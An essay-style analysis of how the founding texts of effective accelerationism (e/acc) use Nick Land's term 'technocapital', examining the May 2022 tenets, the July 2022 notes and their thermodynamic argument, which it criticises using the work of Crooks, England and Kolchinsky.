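# What "technocapital" means in the founding texts of effective accelerationism

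## The founding texts and the word they took from Nick Land

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is an online movement that calls for faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, and opposes most attempts to slow or regulate it. It began on Twitter and the newsletter platform Substack in May 2022, and by the end of 2023 several prominent Silicon Valley investors had declared their support. The founders wanted to speed up technology and market forces, which they treated as a single, self-reinforcing process. They called this process "technocapital", a word they took from the British philosopher Nick Land.

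The founding texts of e/acc never settle what kind of thing technocapital is. Some passages treat it as a system that actually pursues an objective, while others read better as metaphor or as a joke. Elsewhere it is a machine that works for people, or something that people ought to serve. What follows from the claim that technocapital exists depends largely on which reading is meant. The ambiguity arose early because Land's use of the word came with commitments, some of which the founders kept and some of which they rejected.

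### Four pseudonyms and a pun

The movement got its name in a short exchange on Twitter. Screenshots in Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* show a user called jayden (@creatine_cycle) announcing that he had just invented a new philosophy "with the boys". He tagged @zestular (posting as "swarthy"), @BasedBeff (posting as Beff Jezos) and @bayeslord. Swarthy replied with the name. The reply is time-stamped 12:12 a.m. on 31 May 2022, which was still 30 May in time zones further west, and a tweet by bayeslord on the same theme is dated 30 May. On 1 June Beff Jezos described e/acc as what you get when machine-learning engineers have had enough of technocrats who want to be the gatekeepers of AI.

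The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a live audio conversation, Beff Jezos recalled that the founders had met on Twitter, talked about the meaning of life, and bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and what he called the "hallmonitor complex". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that, early on, several users asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja sighed that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

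Burja meant the older accelerationism, without the "effective". This is a family of theories, associated above all with Land, about capitalism and technology speeding each other up. The theories had circulated in universities, art magazines and parts of the internet for years before 2022.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice comparison supported the match. Shortly afterwards, Studio Dirt called him the most recognisable figure in a movement that describes itself as leaderless. His training partly explains why one of the two founding texts reads so much like lecture notes in statistical physics.

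### The texts and their copies

The first founding text is the May post, which swarthy published on Substack on 31 May 2022. It has ten short numbered tenets with tweets between them. It survives mainly in Internet Archive captures and screenshots. The word counts below are based on Know Your Meme's transcription of the screenshots, which is missing tenets 4 and 5.

Six weeks later, on 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a longer argument for the movement in point form. They described the notes, which remain online, as a "physics-first view". The copy used for the count ends with a heading for e/acc "in a nutshell" that has no list under it. Studio Dirt dates the movement's canonical writings from July 2022, which leaves out the May post, where "technocapital" occurs more often and where swarthy defined it.

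Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October 2023. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, did not help found e/acc, but he put its name in his social media profile, and his essay introduced its vocabulary to a far larger audience. He published the full text under his own name, so preservation is not a problem.

The remaining texts are interviews: the Twitter conversation of March 2023, Verdon's appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast on 29 December 2023, and a later episode with the investor Joe Lonsdale. They are better evidence of what the founders came to mean than of what they meant at first. Lonsdale, for instance, reports that Verdon started e/acc as a cultural counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements". That account fits the tweet of 1 June 2022 well enough but fits the May post rather badly, since the post's first tenet is about preserving the light of consciousness.

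Three pieces by Land are also relevant. *Meltdown* uses "technocapital" in its opening sentence. Land first presented it at the Virtual Futures event at Warwick University in May 1994, according to Monoskop, an online archive of art and theory. "Teleoplexy" appeared twenty years later in *#ACCELERATE#*, Mackay and Avanessian's collection of accelerationist writing from Marx onwards. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) restates the whole position in a few pages for new readers.

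| Text | Year | Uses of "technocapital" | Related wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, "Meltdown" | 1994 | One, in "technocapital singularity" | "technocapitalist", once |
| Land, "Teleoplexy" | 2014 | None | "techonomic", "Techonomic Singularity" |
| Land, "Quick-and-Dirty Introduction" | 2017 | None | "capital", "capitalism" |
| May post, in Know Your Meme's copy | 2022 | Three, in tenets 2, 8 and 10 | Tenet 10 has "technocapital singularity" |
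| July notes | 2022 | One, in "technocapital singularity" | "capitalism", "meta-organism" |

The phrase "techno-capital machine" does not appear in either of the 2022 texts, although the missing tenets and list make this slightly uncertain. Andreessen made the phrase famous, and anyone who quotes it as the founders' own is probably attributing his 2023 wording to them.

The founders took the phrase "technocapital singularity" from Land unchanged, and it appears in both of their texts. In "Meltdown", "technocapital" only modifies "singularity", and Land calls the process "capital". In tenet 2, swarthy wrote "technology and market forces" and put "technocapital" in brackets after it. This made the word a noun and gave it a definition, which Land had not done in any of the three pieces.

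### Land's circuit

Land's idea rests on the distinction in control engineering between negative and positive feedback. In a negative feedback loop, a change sets off a response that cancels it. When a room cools, for example, the thermostat switches the heating on and the room returns to its old temperature. In a positive feedback loop, the response adds to the change. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the loudspeaker plays the hum back louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the hum becomes a howl.

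In the 2017 introduction, Land argued that modernity is a runaway feedback loop in which commerce and industry drive each other's growth. For example, a manufacturer sells cloth and spends the profit on better looms. Those looms make cheaper cloth, which attracts more buyers, and the added sales pay for still better looms. If each round increases output by ten per cent, output reaches about 2.6 times its starting level after ten rounds and about 117 times after fifty.

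Land described what this does to everything around it as "deterritorialization," a term he borrowed from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. It means tearing something loose from the place, custom or purpose that held it. For example, a village may have farmed a field by custom for generations. Once the field's title is for sale, a stranger abroad can buy it, and whether anyone ploughs it may depend on the price of grain in another country. Land contrasted deterritorialization with the stabilizing effect of negative feedback and claimed that accelerationism had never really talked about anything else.

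The word "singularity" has a fairly exact sense in "Meltdown". In mathematics, a quantity reaches a singularity when it becomes infinite in a finite time, which requires its growth to keep speeding up. A loop that grows by a fixed percentage in rounds of fixed length becomes enormous but never infinite. Land listed dates at which culture was supposed to pass through thresholds of compression: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The gaps start at 256 years and halve each time, down to one. If the halving continued, the dates would converge on 2012.

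This failed as a forecast, though Land may not have meant it as one, since the piece opens with "The story goes like this" and long stretches read like cyberpunk fiction. But the dates do show that he thought of the singularity as something that began in the Renaissance, when ocean navigation and rational calculation became tied to trade, and that had already captured the Earth before anyone wrote about it.

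"Teleoplexy" is drier and grounds the circuit in economics. Land started from the economist Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital formation as a detour in which people consume less now, put their savings into equipment, and produce more later. Saving and machinery are then parts of one activity. Land therefore wrote, in the opening paragraph that the publisher reproduces in Urbanomic's *Teleoplexy*, that technology and economics have only a "limited, formal distinctiveness" once growth has taken off. He called the combined dynamic "techonomic". This is as close as he came to saying what technocapital is, though he used a different label.

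In the same essay, Land treats capital as an agent with ends of its own. He recounted what he took to be the perennial complaint against modernity, that the means of production have become its ends, so that the machine now exists for itself rather than to serve some other purpose. Land agreed with this description but did not object to what it described. A circuit in which markets select for whatever is more productive and competitive looks as though it has a purpose, which is only further growth. Land coined the word "teleoplexy" for this twisted kind of purpose and held that it was indistinguishable from intelligence.

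In this account, people are material. Land wrote in 2017 that mankind is the "temporary host, not its master". He had been harsher in "Meltdown", where he wrote that capital keeps human characteristics only as a sign of underdevelopment and that man is a "drag" for it to overcome. According to Epoch Magazine, such a view leaves the trade, empire, finance and law of ordinary history real, but makes them surface effects of an underlying runaway dynamic. e-flux adds that, on this view, politics and morality can only get in the way.

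*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's concept of capital, credits him with following real tendencies in capitalism but finds contradictions in his account that give reason to doubt the separation of capital from human subjectivity that he celebrates. That doubt seems justified, because prices reflect what buyers are willing to pay. A system guided by prices is therefore guided partly by human wants, at least until machines do most of the buying.

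In 2014 Land was more careful on this point than his reputation suggests. He wrote that accelerationism has a real object only if the self-directing process exists, and that research might confirm or disconfirm the expected singularity. He also allowed that the singularity could be aborted, for example in the name of "friendly AI". The May post has no such reservations, and its third tenet is that nothing can stop the force.

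### What the founders kept and what they changed

The May post takes much more than one word from Land. It repeats two passages from his 2017 introduction verbatim, and Know Your Meme's transcription shows no credit beside either. One describes accelerationism as "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". In the other, from the introduction's closing lines, Land imagines humans finally noticing the process and crying that they have to do something. Land has accelerationism reply by asking whether they are only saying that now, and whether they should perhaps get started.

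Land uses that answer to mock people who think they can still act. In his next sentence, he writes that the colder variants of accelerationism, the ones that win out, tend to laugh. The May post omits the laughter and uses the borrowed lines to invite people to act. Tenet 9, which comes directly after them, states in capitals that humans have agency right now.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord were more open about their source. They described capitalism as a form of intelligence because, they argued, competition keeps moving resources towards whatever helps civilization maintain itself and grow. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they added that Land had emphasised the same view. They also shared his contempt for planners. In "Meltdown", Land describes chaotic systems ripping through "the last dreams of top-down prediction and control", and they argue more calmly, over several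 paragraphs of the July notes, that central control of a chaotic society must fail. Their use of physics also has a precedent in Land's work, since "Teleoplexy" lists free energy dissipation among the things that rise with capital's intensity.

Land did not treat that rise as good for anyone. In the 2017 introduction, the circuit is "inherently nihilistic" and grows in order to grow. The founders of e/acc found this view unhelpful, if not unbearable. One speaker in the diyhpl.us transcript says his new understanding of the universe pulled him out of a "nihilistic rabbit hole" of thinking that nothing matters if the universe will end in heat death anyway.

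The founding texts value technocapital for what it brings about, whereas Land claims that its only purpose is itself. The May post starts from the preservation of consciousness, and its last tenet describes a future technocapital singularity after which new kinds of consciousness can flourish. The July notes go further, with a call to follow the "will of the universe", a phrase that implies the universe has a direction. Nothing comparable appears in the three pieces by Land.

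The second change concerns what human action can achieve. Land thought that the time available for collective decisions was shrinking towards nothing, so that events "increasingly just happen". He wrote that the point of analysing capitalism is to do more of it, but doing more of it gives nobody control over its direction. The tenth tenet, by contrast, defines e/acc as ideas and practices that seek to raise the probability of the singularity. This only makes sense if the singularity has not yet happened and might never happen, whereas in the first line of "Meltdown" it has already captured the planet.

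Land had made deterritorialization the entire subject, but the May post mentions it only in brackets after tenet 7, alongside "societal instability and mind viruses", as a side effect that readers should expect.

The founders kept more of Land's indifference to the human species than their cheerful tone suggests. In the July notes they profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and outsiders noticed this early. In October 2022 a Twitter user reported that an e/acc supporter had explained the aim to him as letting the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy by themselves. The anecdote is hostile, but Land's readers would have recognised the idea. In the e/acc version, unlike Land's, something worth wanting survives, namely consciousness on another substrate.

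Proponents of e/acc differ in how far they acknowledge this ancestry. According to the abstract of Breland's *Merchants of Death*, a *Mother Jones* article, e/acc's origins go back to Land, whose views are far right, and its current proponents keep their distance from him. The footnote in the July notes is an exception, and so is Andreessen, who lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, as Sobchak points out in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*.

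Writers from the older tradition tend to think that e/acc has kept little of accelerationism but the name. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post introducing a podcast discussion of Andreessen's manifesto, dismisses the movement as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism", then turns to accelerationism's revolutionary sentiments. Mackay and Avanessian had introduced accelerationism as a radical response to capitalism that would push its uprooting tendencies further in the hope of getting beyond it, and they already saw the danger that this could slide into merely championing the market. In an 1848 speech that Land quotes, Marx voted for free trade because he expected it to hasten a social revolution.

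The charge is fair when e/acc is compared with that lineage. The e/acc texts contain no hope of getting beyond capitalism, and much of what the July notes offer on regulation is familiar free-market argument in the vocabulary of complex systems. But "nothing more than" is too strong, because the texts also look forward to minds on non-biological substrates and cite the will of the universe, which market optimists do not usually do.

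The charge also fits Land poorly, because he had no revolution of that kind to betray. He thought that destroying capitalism and intensifying it were the same thing, and he mocked Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams for trying, in their 2013 manifesto, to keep the technological acceleration and discard the capitalism. A better complaint on Land's behalf is in the subtitle of *The no-human future* (2026), an essay by the Land scholar Vincent Lê: "tech bros" treat accelerationism as a weapon, where Land "glimpsed something much darker".

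Land himself has reportedly expressed support for e/acc. Such support would fit his 2017 claim that anything able to feed the acceleration consistently must, by its essence, be capital. A movement that wins money, engineers and lighter regulation for AI would meet that description whatever its members believe about consciousness or space, and on his theory their optimism would also feed the acceleration.

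## The May 2022 tenets: a force that cannot be stopped but can be influenced

Swarthy's ten tenets begin with a goal for humanity and end with a definition of effective accelerationism, but the argument in between is hard to follow. Swarthy declares in the third tenet that nothing can stop technocapital, then in the tenth asks people to increase the likelihood of the singularity it leads to. Taken literally, these tenets nearly contradict each other, and whether they express a sensible position depends on small choices of wording.

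### The tenets in order

Tenet 1 makes preserving "the light of consciousness", a phrase of Elon Musk's, the overarching goal for humanity. Know Your Meme's transcription places the tenet beside a June 2018 tweet in which Musk proposed to preserve that light by settling other planets. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Verdon later using almost the same words. It finds the same aim among longtermists, the effective altruists who give most weight to the very large number of people who might live in the far future. The founders therefore opened with a goal that longtermists, their favourite opponents, could have endorsed.

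Tenet 1 sets the goal without mentioning technology or markets. Swarthy introduces technocapital only in tenet 2, which makes it a means to that goal. It follows that if slower growth ever kept consciousness safer, tenet 1 would favour slower growth, though swarthy did not draw this conclusion. Land's theory does not allow for such a case, because it recognises no purpose outside the process.

According to tenet 2, technocapital is accelerating in its "power and abilities", and according to tenet 3, this force cannot be stopped. A less confident tweet, which bayeslord had posted the day before, follows tenet 3. Bayeslord admitted to being "a bit apprehensive about all of this" but thought that the train was not slowing down. In bayeslord's view, nobody could re-engineer the economy to avoid it or melt the GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so people would have to solve every problem "online".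 In computing, an online method processes each piece of data as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole set, so bayeslord probably meant that people have to make repairs while the train is moving.

Scholars call this view technological determinism. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) defines it as the belief that technology is the primary driver of social change, and gives the example of crediting the spread of literacy mainly to the printing press. Tenets 2 and 3 fit the definition fairly well, though swarthy treats markets as a driver alongside technology. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, who sees inevitability as central to this way of thinking and finds its story of progress "kind of ahistorical". Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flight in 2003, which gives his objection some support. Swarthy could answer that tenet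 3 is about technology and markets as a whole, which carried on without Concorde, but then it is unclear whether the tenet implies that any single technology, including AI, cannot be stopped.

Know Your Meme's transcription then skips tenets 4 and 5. Journalists have quoted the phrase "the next evolution of consciousness" from e/acc texts, and it probably comes from one of these two tenets. None of the other eight contains it, and tenet 10 refers to "emergent consciousness" as if the idea were already familiar. The phrase "going back is not an option" is less likely to come from the missing tenets. Santiago Cortés attributes it to the movement's manifesto, but she says the same document claims roots in the second law of thermodynamics, which the eight surviving tenets never mention. She was more likely quoting a later text.

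Tenet 6 describes technology as leverage. Better technology lets fewer people do more damage, which makes it easier to "extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe". Swarthy then added that trying to stall progress "isn't risk free". Nearly everyone in the AI debate could accept this modest claim, because it leaves open whether stalling is more dangerous than going ahead. According to Truthdig, Verdon later wrote that stagnation is "far more dangerous than growth" and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, at zero or near zero. That estimate is in tension with tenet 6's warning about extinction.

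According to tenet 7, rapid social change will bring instability and "mind viruses". The brackets after the tenet pair deterritorialization with its counterpart, reterritorialization, in which new ties replace the old ones. In the earlier example of the village field, reterritorialization happens when the stranger who buys the land puts up a fence and writes a lease.

According to tenet 8, those who are first to "usher in and control the hyper-parameters of AI/technocapital" will have immense agency over the future of consciousness. The slash implies that AI and technocapital are nearly the same thing, although tenet 2 defines technocapital far more broadly.

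Land's exchange about getting started comes next, followed by tenet 9 in capitals. In Know Your Meme's transcription, the tenet is that humans have agency right now and can affect "the advent of the inflection in this process". The word "inflection" comes from a transcribed screenshot, so it can't support much interpretation. Swarthy surely meant it in the looser business sense, the moment when a curve turns sharply upwards. In mathematics, an inflection is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends, which on an S-shaped growth curve is where growth starts to slow.

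Tenet 10 defines e/acc by its aim to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity". The flourishing of emergent consciousness comes second, introduced by "subsequently". Santiago Cortés quotes the same wording, so the transcription is probably reliable here. Beneath the tenet is a tweet in which Beff Jezos credits a "fractal optimization algorithm" with creating life and intelligence, an idea that he and bayeslord developed six weeks later.

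The meaning of "technocapital" changes twice in the tenets. It is a force in tenets 2 and 3, a system with adjustable settings in tenet 8, and in tenet 10 a route to an event that may or may not happen.

### The hyperparameter image

A machine-learning model contains numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the data. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose, usually before training starts. They include the size of the model, the length of the training run and the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is.

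A model with a single parameter, w, shows the difference. Suppose its error is w², which is lowest when w is zero. A standard training method multiplies the slope of the error, 2w, by the learning rate r and subtracts the result from w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 2r. If w starts at 1 and r is 0.1, w shrinks by a fifth at every step and is about 0.11 after ten. If r is 1.1, every step overshoots zero, and w is about 6.2 after ten steps. The training rule is the same in both runs and the engineer never picks a value for w, but the choice of r determines whether w approaches zero or grows without limit.

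Applied to technocapital, the word suggests indirect control. Nobody would decide which inventions succeed, but somebody might set the conditions under which firms and laboratories compete, such as the length of patents or the supply of chips. The word also helps explain why swarthy cared about who gets there first, since engineers fix many settings before a run begins and a bad choice may not show until much later.

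But the image undermines tenet 3. An engineer who controls the learning rate can set it to zero, which stops w from changing, and one who controls the length of the run can end it. If technocapital has hyperparameters in a similar sense, whoever controls them can stop it. The comparison also assumes that the engineer is outside the model, but everyone who could adjust technocapital earns a living within it.

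The May tenets presented hyperparameters as a source of immense agency, but July's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is much less hopeful about them. There, Beff Jezos and bayeslord gave "sudden changes in system hyperparameters, e.g. changes in regulations" as an example of top-down intervention, and complained that technocrats predict the results with models that are far too simple. They also held that accurate control of a chaotic, partly hidden system is practically impossible, and made no exception for engineers. This makes it hard to believe a defense they might offer, that engineers understand hyperparameters better than officials do.

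Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes e/acc as wanting to keep any one party or government from controlling the overall process. Tenet 8 can just about be read that way, as a warning against letting a few people control the settings. The 1 June tweet against gatekeepers supports this reading. But the next tenet states in capitals that readers have agency right now, which makes tenet 8 look more like an invitation to take control of the settings before others do.

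### Raising the probability of a certainty

If the technocapital singularity is certain to arrive whatever people do, its probability is always 1. Every action then maximizes that probability, including campaigning for a ban on AI or doing nothing, so tenet 10 gives no one a reason to choose one action over another.

Swarthy's argument gives opponents influence over S as well. If the work of e/acc supporters raises the probability of S, then anyone who talks them out of that work, or outlaws it, lowers the probability.

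The two tenets do not contradict each other on their own, because tenet 3 is about a force and tenet 10 is about an event. Technology and markets could keep growing forever without reaching a singularity, just as steady percentage growth never becomes infinite. The tenets conflict only if technocapital leads to the singularity when nothing stops it. Swarthy may have stated this premise in tenet 4 or 5. It would be vague in any case, because "singularity" has no agreed meaning. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports nine overlapping theories of it. But swarthy probably took the premise for granted, since tenet 9 refers to "the" inflection in the process as though one were on its way.

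One way to reconcile the two claims is to say that the force is certain but its outcome is not. Bayeslord's train fits this reading, because passengers who cannot stop a train can still influence what happens on board. The idea of a singularity that is sure to come in some unknown way is much older than e/acc. *Making AI Inevitable* traces it to the computer scientist and science fiction author Vernor Vinge. In 1983 he argued that we could be surer of the singularity than of the technical process that would bring it about, and he called that process "not important". Swarthy would have to disagree that the process is unimportant, since tenet 8 makes the future of consciousness depend on who sets the terms.

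This repair does not work for tenet 10. If the singularity is coming anyway, the goal should be to maximize the chance that consciousness flourishes once it comes. Swarthy put the probability of the singularity first, with flourishing to follow. Reversing that order would also remove much of what distinguishes e/acc from longtermism, because longtermists, according to Truthdig, also want a universe full of conscious beings and think everything depends on how people build AGI.

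Tenet 6 suggests another answer, that the singularity is certain unless civilization destroys itself first. Its probability is then one minus the probability of that destruction, so people can raise it by making destruction less likely, and tenet 10 can be read literally. This reading weakens tenet 3. Extinction would stop technocapital, so "cannot be stopped" has to mean that nobody can stop it on purpose and survive.

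Even then, going faster does not necessarily help. Suppose that the singularity is a hundred years away and that civilization runs a 0.5 per cent risk of destroying itself each year. The chance of reaching the singularity is just over 60 per cent. If acceleration halves the wait and leaves the yearly risk unchanged, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. But swarthy had just written that destruction gets easier as technology advances. If moving twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, the chance falls back to just over 60 per cent.

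Acceleration improves the odds only if enough of the danger comes from the passing of time rather than from the new technology itself. That may well be true of asteroids, or of a stagnant world that keeps its nuclear weapons. Truthdig notes that the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill also thinks stagnation could raise the risk of extinction. Swarthy needed such an argument but offered only the phrase "isn't risk free".

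Or perhaps the arrival is certain and only the date is open. The movement's name supports this reading, as does tenet 9, where people can affect an "advent". In the July notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote of aiming to accelerate the advent of the process's limit, with no mention of its probability. Tenet 10 does mention probability, but it fits this reading if it means the probability of a singularity by some deadline. If the singularity has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, it is certain to arrive eventually, and the chance that it arrives within fifty years is about 64 per cent. Raising the yearly chance to 4 per cent raises the fifty-year chance to about 87 per cent without changing the certainty of eventual arrival.

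The post sets no deadline, however, and tenet 1 gives no reason to hurry for its own sake. Preserving consciousness makes an early singularity better than a late one only if waiting is dangerous, so the case for hurrying depends on tenet 6.

The most defensible version of the post combines the last two repairs. Nobody can halt technocapital deliberately, but civilization might still wreck itself on the way, and arriving sooner leaves less time for that to happen. This position is coherent and even plausible, but it depends on a comparison of risks that swarthy never made. It also turns e/acc into a theory about how to avoid extinction, which is how many effective altruists would describe their own work on AI.

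### Anti-praxis and the missing laugh

Another group of accelerationists had already avoided the problem by never promising to make the process more likely. In 2017 Land wrote that "brilliant young thinkers" were now carrying accelerationism forward, under the name unconditional accelerationism, or u/acc. They rejected the conditions that left-wing and right-wing accelerationists attached to the process and held that no political programme could direct it. They called this attitude "anti-praxis".

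Although the term sounds like advice to do nothing, Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* takes "praxis" to mean practice that has become institutionalized and anti-praxis to be "a kind of de-institutionalised practice". On this view, people still act, but no party or state can steer history through their actions. The four pseudonymous posters worked in a highly de-institutionalized way, publishing through a newsletter. But in tenet 10 they call for practices that change the odds of a world-historical event, which is the sort of ambition that anti-praxis rules out.

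Know Your Meme reports that swarthy defended e/acc against confusion with effective altruism and right-wing accelerationism. Its account of that defence does not mention unconditional accelerationism (u/acc), the related view that tenet 3 most resembles. Unconditional accelerationists can easily accept tenet 3 because they have no equivalent of tenet 10. But this also leaves them with little practical guidance to offer, and e/acc appealed to engineers and founders largely because it offered some.

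The lines borrowed from Land fit u/acc better than e/acc. The post opens with his line about accelerationism as the self-awareness of capitalism, but Swarthy placed it directly above a tenet about the goal of humanity. The line ends with "We haven't seen anything yet", which Land was quoting from Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972).

In the second borrowing, swarthy leaves out both the laughter that follows and the preceding sentence, in which Land predicts that the human species will "completely inevitably" come to see the process as a problem. In the essay, the cry that we have to do something is therefore part of the inevitable process. Without that sentence, the exchange reads as if people have become aware of the process and freely decided to act.

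The omitted sentence also suggests a way to reconcile tenets 3 and 9 that swarthy didn't take. Ancient philosophers discussed an "idle argument" that a sick man who is fated to recover has no reason to call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that he may be fated to recover by calling one. Similarly, technocapital might be unstoppable because people will keep pushing it. The singularity would not arrive if everyone stopped, but that won't happen. Human action would then matter a great deal, as tenet 9 states, even though the force cannot be stopped. Land could accept all of this and still laugh. Tenet 10 remains a problem, because the singularity's overall probability would already be one, leaving nothing to maximize.

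## The July 2022 notes: from thermodynamics to capitalism as a form of intelligence

In the May post, swarthy gave no reason why technocapital should accelerate or why nobody could stop it. Six weeks later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord offered a reason from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they said they had put together quickly. They argued that the same tendency that first produced living cells went on to produce minds, companies and markets, so capitalism is a late stage of a process that matter undergoes anyway.

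The July 2022 notes start from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis that the physicist Jeremy England set out in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). England proposed that particles continuously driven by an outside energy source, such as light or an electric current, tend to end up in arrangements that absorbed and released a lot of energy as they formed. The founders' argument goes from this hypothesis to the technocapital singularity in nine steps, few of which have any scientific support.

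| Step | What Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Matter rearranges itself to extract energy, through dissipative adaptation | Cited result, though England offered it as a hypothesis |
| Direction | The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter turns more free energy into entropy | Cited result, misread |
| Replication | More copies use up free energy faster, which is "more optimal" | Assertion |
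| Evolution | Natural selection is a special case of the same principle | Assertion, close to a published argument |
| Intelligence | The same adaptation, on a shorter timescale | Analogy |
| Consciousness | A natural limit of intelligence beyond a certain scale | Assertion |
| Meta-organisms | States and companies are wholes that compete for resources | Analogy |
| Capitalism | "A form of intelligence" that maintains and enlarges civilization | Analogy, resting on an assertion about markets |
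| Singularity | The "asymptotic limit" of the process | Assertion |

In their first step, the founders wrote that matter extracts "energy and utility" from its environment. England's equations include energy, heat and entropy, but not utility. When the founders turned to markets, they described capitalism as capturing "any sort of utility/energy", as if energy, a physical quantity, were the same as whatever a civilization finds useful.

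### The Crooks relation

Entropy is, roughly, the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Each increase in entropy equal to Boltzmann's constant multiplies the number of arrangements by e, or about 2.7. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall on average. In a very small system, however, it sometimes falls briefly, and physicists can calculate how often.

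The chemist Gavin Crooks proved the relevant result in 1999, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*. His example is a gas in a cylinder whose walls keep it in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature. A piston compresses the gas at a steady speed, and in the reverse process it lets the gas expand at the same speed. The entropy produced, ω, differs a little each time because the molecules never start in quite the same positions. Crooks showed that

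P_forward(+ω) / P_reverse(−ω) = e^ω

The left side is the probability that compression produces ω units of entropy, divided by the probability that expansion destroys the same amount. If ω is 5, the first probability is about 148 times the second. One joule of heat released at room temperature corresponds to more than 10²⁰ units, so nobody ever sees a warm floor cool slightly and throw a dropped ball back up.

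Beff Jezos and bayeslord cited a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates Jarzynski's and Crooks's results with the separate fluctuation-dissipation theorem. The first two are related, as *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) describes Crooks's result as a detailed version of an earlier relation by Chris Jarzynski. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem concerns small disturbances and, as *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) explains, holds only to first order in the disturbance, whereas Jarzynski's relation is exact.

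That slip is harmless, but the phrase "exponentially favors" is misleading. Crooks compared the probability of a process with that of its reverse, but the founders wrote as if he had compared the probabilities of different futures. Suppose a molecule in state A can move to B, producing 2 units of entropy, or to C, producing 20, with a single route to each. The move from A to B is then about 7 times as likely as the move back, and the move from A to C is about 485 million times as likely as the move back. These ratios don't determine whether the molecule will go to B or to C. If a high energy barrier separates A from C, the chance of reaching C in the next hour might be one in a trillion, while the chance of reaching B is one in two. Firewood can sit in a shed for years for the same reason, although burning it would produce far more entropy.

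The theorem also concerns a system in contact with a heat bath. The system starts and ends either in equilibrium or in a steady state that looks the same when time runs backwards. The universe has no heat bath outside it. An economy has surroundings, but it doesn't start or end in anything like equilibrium.

### England's minimum cost of a copy

England brought this physics to living things in a paper that the founders probably had in mind, although they gave no title. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), he considered a replicator that copies itself at a rate g and decays at a rate δ, where decay means that it falls back into exactly the ingredients that went into it. In a short time dt, the chance of a copy is g dt, and the chance that the new copy comes apart again is δ dt. Copying is therefore g/δ times as likely as its reverse. England averaged a relation like Crooks's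 over all the microscopic routes from one replicator to two, and obtained

entropy produced per replication ≥ ln(g/δ)

If a replicator copies itself 1,000 times as fast as it decays, each replication has to produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. For a ratio of a million, the minimum is 13.8. The statistical relation behind the inequality is fairly secure, because *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives it without England's assumption that the particles move at random.

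But the existence of a minimum doesn't make larger amounts more likely. If a replicator's copying rate is 1,000 times its decay rate, it satisfies the inequality whether it produces 7 units per copy or 7 million. Faster growth also doesn't always require a higher minimum. A molecule that copies itself 1,000 times a day and decays once a day has the same minimum, 6.9 units, as one whose rates are 10 and 0.01, yet its net growth rate is a hundred times higher. England pointed this out himself and suggested that fragility could be an advantage for a replicator.

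England did claim that, of two replicators with the same durability and internal entropy, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. The founders' idea that replication is "more optimal" because it burns free energy quickly may come from this claim. But England was describing an upper limit on growth rate, and an organism can waste energy without getting any closer to that limit.

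In the 2012 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England estimated *E. coli*'s minimum heat output from the time its proteins would take to fall apart in water. The measured output was less than three times that minimum, and he found such efficiency remarkable in an organism that can also adapt to many other environments.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, denies that the inequality constrains how fast organisms grow and die. He accepts the general theory but applies it to a population of n replicators, where the minimum becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n. For a ratio of 1,000, this is 6.9 units when n is 1 and 27.6 when n is a billion. But the entropy produced in assembling one copy depends on the replicator's chemistry and cannot keep rising with the population. Kolchinsky concludes that no replicator can both copy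 itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per replicator.

Living things usually break down into waste instead, by a chemical route that has no fixed relation to the way they grew. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation. Putting that rate into England's formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units, but the bacterium actually produces about 330 billion. As Kolchinsky points out, 7.6 units is less than a cell dissipates by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its basic fuel. His case is persuasive, and it further weakens the founders' argument, because a minimum so far below what cells actually produce could hardly affect evolution at all.

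### Does matter prefer to dissipate?

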